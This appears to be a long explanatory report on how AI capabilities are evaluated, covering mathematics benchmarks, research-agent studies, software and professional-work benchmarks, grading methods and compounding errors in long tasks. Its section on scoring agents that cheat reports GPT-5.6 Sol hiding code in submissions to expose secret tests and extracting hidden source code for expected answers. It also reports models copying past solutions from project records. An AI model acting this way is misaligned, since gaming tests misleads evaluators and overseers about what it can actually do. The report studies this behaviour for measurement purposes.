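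A model settles a conjecture in the benchmark by proving or disproving it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The model works alone, with software for calculation and offline copies of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

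Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so the harness calculated its costs at the lower rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its unsuccessful attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This excluded Astra's $405 disproof of the 1931 conjecture. Astra had shown that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as anyone likes, if *n* is large enough.

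With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the others and settled none of them. The computing for all its attempts cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that records later solutions by anyone, listed 17 settled conjectures by 29 October.

These scores may understate how much mathematics the models can do, because a model might find the right argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's questions with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version, which others wrote later, needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original proof could cite.

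People also did some of the work before any model started. Several of Erdős's questions were vague enough to have more than one reading, and Bloom chose the reading that best captured the spirit of each, which in Simon's terms turned an open problem into a closed one. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems rather than to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

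### What others have verified of OpenAI's mathematics

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts.

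About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If so, the model made progress on roughly 9% of them, though nobody outside the company can check that figure without the list of failures.

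OpenAI had already announced a more famous result in September. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages.

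The paper came with a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late October the company also claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee of physicists examines them, so outsiders can't verify the proof yet.

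A later and larger claim comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a forum post reporting that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, on 20 November. A forum post is weak evidence for a claim this important.

Even if some of these results fail, AI systems can clearly solve closed problems that had defeated mathematicians. It is much less clear whether they can find such problems. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. These mathematicians suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

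### Giving agents the questions of unpublished papers

For evidence about open problems, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set questions that researchers had already answered in private. They call their method a shadow evaluation:

1. The researchers find a good paper that isn't yet public, and its authors write out its central question without hinting at a promising approach.
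2. An AI agent works on the question for several days and writes a paper of its own.
3. The original authors review the agent's paper as they would a submission to a conference.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics processors for experiments and full internet access. It could also get reviews of its drafts from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

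The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This fits an earlier experiment by the same group, in which an agent built and published an iPhone app.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent that wrote the tables paper had tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data from the model's internal signals. When they failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion a huge leap.

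Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five failings:

- The agents had poor judgement about what counts as good research. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and treated weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism without imagination. When an AI reviewer found a basic flaw, they usually added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiment.
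- They didn't abandon approaches that weren't working. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction after that, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.
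- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

The team repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, Codex, to check whether the first harness had caused the agents' failings. The new agent failed in much the same ways, although it did find a real dataset whose data had changed over time, while the others had mostly created such changes artificially. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

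### How much two rejections show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often such agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median answer was 30%. If that was right for each paper independently, both would fail about half the time. The rejections also don't show that open problems are harder for AI than unsolved closed ones, because in the benchmark run Astra would have had a 94% chance of failing on both of two Erdős conjectures picked at random.

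The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that has since become public, so that others can check their reading. The study also had no human comparison group. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing, and a human team given six days might also have produced poor work.

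The logs are more informative than the scores. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to the reviewers' own early ideas. The agents would probably have done well on a narrow test that required only a research plan. They went wrong later, when they had to decide how to respond to disappointing evidence. More time alone would probably not have helped, since both agents stopped with money left.

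Two of the five failings, forgetting instructions and misjudging the budget, would also make an agent do badly on a long closed task. The other three are closer to what Simon described, because they concern what would count as success and when to replace one problem with another.

The evidence is also becoming dated. The study shows how two systems from mid-2026 failed, and stronger models have appeared since. The team could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research. The team plans to repeat the study with newer systems.

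### Is progress confined to what a program can check?

The contrast between the mathematics and the rejected papers fits a common view of AI progress. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued that current AI can reliably automate a type of task if the model's training text covers the relevant knowledge and the task supplies verifiable feedback. In their account, recent systems improve an answer by repeatedly proposing, checking and revising it, which fails if nothing can check it. The later results in mathematics fit this view well, since mathematicians have published a vast literature and Lean can check a proof.

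Roitblat goes further. He thinks AI systems succeed because people have already done the difficult part by giving the problem its structure, and he doubts that these systems can have insights of their own. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try one arrangement after another, but the insight is that none can work, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour. According to Roitblat, current models can repeat a published insight like this one but can't produce one for a problem with no known answer.

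That claim now looks wrong, or at least much too strong. Erdős's 1931 conjecture had no known answer, and Astra disproved it by constructing a sequence of matrices and deriving the sets of numbers from them. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that experts need time to tell a new idea from a clever combination of old ones. But if Roitblat's standard excludes new combinations of known methods, it also excludes much of human mathematics. His other claim holds up better, at least for this benchmark, because people chose the conjectures and settled what they meant before any model started work.

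AI has made some progress on tasks that no program can check. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for a person more often than not, and no automatic test measures how human a conversation seems. Developers can train models on people's ratings instead, although these cost more and are less consistent than a proof checker. It is harder to tell whether training on checkable tasks also improves work that isn't checkable.

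The shadow evaluations offer weak evidence that reasoning skills learned on problems with checkable answers carry over to work that can't be scored automatically, such as literature reviews. Developers train models to reason largely on checkable problems. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers than it did later with reasoning on. However, the researchers also changed the harness between the trial runs and the main ones, and reasoning more uses more computing, so either of these could also explain the improvement.

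In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay about the study, the researchers expect rapid near-term progress wherever results can be verified, such as in making AI systems run faster. They don't think this alone will lead to explosive progress in AI research as a whole. This is a forecast, and two rejected papers aren't enough evidence to settle it.

If AI systems could learn to judge open-ended work such as research reliably, developers could train agents on their verdicts, and the lack of an automatic check would matter less. The agents' own reviewer showed some promise, since it never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have accepted none of the drafts.

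## How grading limits what a test measures

The two agents that wrote research papers failed because the experts grading them read the papers. A program that checked only whether the code ran and a PDF existed would have passed both. The grader determines how narrow the output side of a test's interface is, because anything it doesn't read can't affect the score. If a system hands in 50 pages but the grader checks only a number on the last page, the test is as narrow as if the system had submitted only that number.

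### Five kinds of grader

The simplest grader compares the answer with a stored one. For the question about the price of honey, it would check for "£8". It gives the same mark to a system that worked out the profit at each price and to one that guessed correctly, and it rejects "eight pounds" unless its author allowed for that wording.

Unit tests allow a wider check of software. Each is a short program that runs part of another program and checks the result, for example that a function for adding 20% tax returns £120 when given £100. For prose, pictures or plans, a tester can use another language model as the grader, pay experts to grade the work, or give it to the person who needs it and see whether they accept it.

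| Grader | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Almost nothing | The final answer | Passes guesses and memorised answers; fails correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | Low, once someone has written the tests | What the program does in the cases the tests include | Passes incomplete or unreadable code; fails correct code that differs from what the tests' author had in mind |
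| Language model | Low to moderate | Any text or file the model can process | Favours certain styles, or an answer's place in the list |
| Expert | Often an hour or more of a professional's time | The whole piece of work, including style and judgement | Experts disagree with each other |
| Real user | The user's time, plus any harm from bad work | Whether the work serves its purpose | Depends on taste and circumstances; misses faults that show up later |

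Carro and colleagues warn that a language model may prefer its own outputs, so the grader should come from a different model family than the model being tested. They also separate the criterion, such as whether a program is correct, from the metric, such as the percentage of tests it passes. Someone who treats the two as the same can't ask how well the metric measures the criterion.

The choice of grader also affects which tasks get into a test. In its study of long tasks, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, used only tasks that a program can score. METR acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that this tends to make the tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) write in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough for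 a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. Scores can then rise without a matching rise in ability outside the test.

### How SWE-bench scores a code change

Software is a good case for comparing graders, because the same piece of work can go to a program and to a person. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each problem works as follows:

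1. The researchers find a bug report or feature request that a programmer has already dealt with. The programmer's change must also have added or altered tests.
2. They restore the code to its earlier state and give it to the model with the text of the report. The model doesn't see the tests.
3. The model writes a change to the code.
4. The harness applies the change and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once someone has solved the problem. The second set, usually several dozen tests, passes both before and after, and shows whether the change has broken anything else.
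5. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

A change that fixes most of the bug therefore gets no credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that such a change is scored the same as one that breaks other code, or as no usable change at all.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Even then, Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests wouldn't be enough, because models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than people's. The tests check only what the code does when it runs. A change that works gets full marks even if it copies 200 lines from another file, and the next programmer who finds a bug in those lines will have to fix it in both files.

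### Changes that pass the tests but aren't ready to use

The maintainers of a shared software project review proposed changes and either merge them into the code or ask for more work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this kind of review with test results on 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes, one per task, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

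Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the finding about passing work is based on four changes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke the project's formatting rules. One didn't do the main thing the task required, which the tests should have caught. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a typical task in the set.

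A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four active maintainers review 296 changes by five AI models. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that engineers had checked for fairness, and most had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know which changes were human, and they accepted only 68% of those.

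That figure shows how much maintainers' verdicts vary, so METR adjusted for it by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 50%. After this adjustment, models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap also seemed to widen over time, but the evidence was weak and depended on which models METR included.

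METR gave each agent one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. An agent that leaves out documentation but writes it correctly when asked had the ability all along. If an agent still can't fix a bug after three rounds of comments, it probably lacks the ability. Even a careful expert can't tell these cases apart from a single submission.

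The maintainers rejected some changes for style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The share of accepted changes hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but on many problems where the older model's code had failed the tests, the newer model's code failed only on quality. A score that counted only acceptances would have missed this improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, and a score based only on tests would have missed most of that improvement.

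### Correct changes that fail the tests

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 82 of them (59.4%).

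In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to fix a tool that draws diagrams of programs but ignored some of the information in the code. The original programmer's fix included a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests loaded it by name. The problem description doesn't include that name, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked its work.

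In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one example, a person's change had fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only the third, but the tests covered all three, and models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI picked out because a strong model found them hard. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500. If no one could solve them without inside knowledge, a system without that knowledge could not score much above 84%, and the best systems had reached 80.9%. Most of their remaining failures might then be due to flaws in the problems rather than a lack of ability.

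METR's maintainers seemed to find far fewer such errors. They read 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. But many of these changes may have been wrong, and reviewing a wrong change doesn't show whether the test would also reject a correct one. METR's sample was also small, and it wasn't limited to problems that a strong model found difficult.

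Faulty tests are harder to interpret when a model remembers the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required an option named `edit_only` that the problem description didn't specify. The model's private reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the published release notes of a later version of the software. On a problem like this, a capable model fails unless it has seen the answer, so the score measures exposure to the answer more than programming ability.

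OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. After a similar audit, OpenAI withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and researchers together judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers working separately judged 34.1% broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who independently audited the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

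The estimates differ partly because "broken" includes more than "unsolvable". Some of OpenAI's broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests can explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another testing organisation, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

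OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' failures are the benchmark's fault, but its worked examples are easy to check. The tests are faulty because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and never meant them to judge every possible solution.

### Whole pieces of professional work

Most professional work has no unit tests, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, used experts to grade work from 44 occupations, including documents, spreadsheets, slides and videos. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, a finished piece of work by a human expert, and often reference files. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

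For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the human's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes named itself in its output. Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

This kind of grading took an expert 109 minutes per comparison on average, so the researchers also trained a language model to do it. The model agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. The model therefore looks nearly as reliable as a person, but any single verdict from either is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version that uses only a language model for grading. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the scores from expert graders,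 even though the tasks are the same.

The cost of checking matters to users as well as testers. Suppose that an expert tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the job alone if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time as

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for review, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the expert would need without the model. For GPT-5, M is between four and five minutes, R is 109 minutes, w is 0.39 and H is 404 minutes. That gives about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%, although the model works 90 times as fast as the expert.

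GDPval also provides a clear case of missing quality, since more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. GPT-5 could produce clean PDFs but hadn't been checking them. When the researchers told it to convert its files into images and inspect them before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Graders then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the entire project. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5, which scored 39% on GDPval, succeeded on 1.7%.

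The same model therefore looks close to professional standard in one test and almost useless in the other. Different graders can't explain most of this gap, because in both tests people compared the work with a professional's. The tasks differ more than the graders do. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, roughly four times as long as the GDPval tasks, and win rates within GDPval fall as tasks get longer. Many of the projects also need video, sound or three-dimensional models, and a client can refuse such work because a file won't open or a house changes shape between two views.

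GDPval's requests also limit what it measures, because they often explain where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to lay out the result. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. In the previous section's terms, the full request closes a problem that would have been partly open at work. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require talking to other people or using a company's own software.

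Neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI could do. A win rate counts every loss equally, but the losses varied in severity. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but not as good as the human's. About 3% of the failures would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis, and a hospital would care far more about those than about the average. These first scores are also about a year old, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

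### How to score an agent that cheats

Grading only the result doesn't show how the agent got it. This became a serious problem in June, when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

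METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no honest attempts left.

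Marking cheats as failures suits an employer who wants to know how often the agent will do the work as instructed. But it probably underestimates capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts, which gives the middle figure, assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on other tasks of the same length. That assumption may be wrong, because the model may have cheated mostly where it was stuck. A tester could learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

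It isn't always obvious which solutions a test should count. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original programmer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts. At work, though, a programmer who found a finished solution in the project's records should use it. Doing so is a shortcut in a test of programming ability but good practice in a test of whether the bug gets fixed, so the tester has to decide which of the two the test is for and say in the instructions whether existing solutions are allowed.

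METR doesn't regard any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of other leading systems, but based this on benchmark results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

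## Long tasks and the effect of a system's own earlier errors

An agent can get nearly every step of a long job right and still seldom finish it, because there are many chances to go wrong. How often it finishes depends on its error rate, whether it notices its mistakes, and how it handles the situations they lead to.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the agent finishes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, an agent with a chance p of getting each step right completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

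H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps if p is 99%, and 693 steps if p is 99.9%. These two agents would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, although one can do jobs ten times as long as the other. Progress in AI can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of the jobs that systems can finish grows quickly.

The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. A programmer who mistypes a name usually gets an error message and corrects the name. If the agent in the example catches and repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance rises to 90%. A test that scores each step separately doesn't measure the ability to repair mistakes.

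Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose the agent's error rate still averages 1% per step, but half of its jobs are familiar, with a rate of 0.1%, and half are unfamiliar, with a rate of 1.9%. Without repairs, it would finish 90% of the familiar jobs and 15% of the unfamiliar ones, or 53% overall. This clustering raises the overall success rate, but it makes second attempts less useful, because the agent tends to fail the same jobs again.

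Dependence between mistakes can be more harmful when one mistake makes the next more likely. This doesn't matter if the first mistake ruins the job, but if the agent can repair its mistakes, it has to correct old ones while making new ones at a growing rate.

### Situations that a system creates for itself

A static test measures how often a system errs in situations someone else prepared. Once the system is running, its own actions help determine what it faces next.

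*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies this problem in programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any views from the edge of the road. On views like those in the recordings, the program has a small probability ε of steering wrongly. When it eventually does, it drifts towards the edge, where the view is unlike anything it has learned from. It is then more likely to steer wrongly again and go further off course.

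In the worst case, the program gets every decision wrong after its first mistake. A mistake at the first of T decisions then spoils all T of them, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. If the chance of a first mistake is at most ε at each step, the expected number of wrong decisions is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell's general limit is εT², which also covers cases where the risk is concentrated at the start. With ε at 0.1%, a program that recovers immediately makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 decisions and 0.2 in 200. A program that never recovers makes about 5 in 100 and 19 in 200.

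This is an upper limit, and many programs do better. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do have costs that grow this fast. Their remedy is to let the program drive, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the training data and train it again. After several rounds, the data include situations that the program's own mistakes lead to, such as drifting onto the verge. If the expert could recover from any of the program's mistakes within a few steps, the expected cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T². The method did better than earlier approaches on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

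The result also applies to testing. Two programs can have the same error rate on the expert's recordings even if one steers back from the verge and the other leaves the road, so a static test on those recordings isn't enough to assess driving. The tester could add pictures taken from the verge, but would have to know in advance where each program was likely to go wrong.

Language models first learn to imitate human text, but developers now also train them on their own attempts at tasks, which gives them practice at recovering from mistakes. The worst case therefore won't necessarily occur. Only experiments can show whether the models' earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

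### Models that can see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment with a task that requires almost no skill. The model gets a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

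The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong. The decline could have come from the record getting longer or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong.

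When the record contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest this happens because models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. People, by contrast, usually get better at a simple task as they repeat it.

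Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. This may be because developers train such models to get the right result, which makes them less likely to continue a pattern. It may also be because the harness removed their earlier reasoning, so they started fresh each turn. If so, losing earlier reasoning helps in this task, although it held models back in ARC-AGI-3. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped a model that didn't reason. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well, because the checks used up their limited space for text and sometimes contained new mistakes.

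Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Several large models that answered without reasoning couldn't get beyond six.

These models date from 2025, and adding up a list doesn't require a language model. To see whether the problem arises in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three other agent tests. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed. The researchers acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, which is why they used the artificial task for their main experiment.

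### One message or several

A model can also mislead itself by guessing before it has all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks with the information either in one message or spread over several. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. The correct answer is five hours. In the multi-message version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals one detail at a time. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will probably say three hours.

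The researchers used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran each conversation ten times. Spreading the information over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models given the same pieces as a list in one message scored 95% as well as they did on the original instruction. Scores fell even though the models had several chances to answer in the longer version, where a conversation ended as soon as they gave a correct answer.

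Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's score in its better runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Most models could therefore still do many of the tasks, but an unlucky early turn could make them fail. Two messages were enough to cause the problem in the two models tested for this.

Models often filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a complete answer too soon and then kept relying on it. In a further experiment, the simulated user repeated every detail in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1% without this reminder and 90.9% when it received all the details in its first message. The reminder contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers.

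The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the others. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' result, but their running-total task leaves out no information, so the model never has to guess. Laban and colleagues found that the reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, and that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning may keep a model from copying an obvious pattern of mistakes, but not from guessing before it has all the facts.

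### Whether newer models still get lost

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of these tasks and ran them on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average score fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. The newest models did much better at programming, where Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99% in both conditions and GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%.

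The database results are harder to believe. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% in the longer version, compared with 93% to 99% with one message. Models that differ in ability don't usually get such similar scores, so part of this drop may come from the test's conversations or scoring.

Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then reject it. This lowered the average score by a further eight points, even though the task had not changed. In one conversation, Jairus earned $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each did 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's pay to $0.90 and then withdrew the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and calculated a difference of $8 in their earnings instead of $6. Scores fell by about as much when a static test included a rejected proposal, but the tester has to think of including one.

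*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) suggests that newer models cope well in some fields when the user simply gives details late. GPT-5.5's score on school maths problems fell only from 99% to 96% when the user held back details and revealed them in two later messages. On a web-search task, the same delay lowered its score by 19 points. When the user also revised details and switched between tasks, making six changes in all, its maths score fell to 80.5%. Switching tasks lowered performance the most, perhaps because the model then has to discard more of what came before.

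Some of the worst results in that study probably reflect the harness. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software problems after the six changes, largely because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn. GPT-5.5 fell only from 86% to 80% under the same limit.

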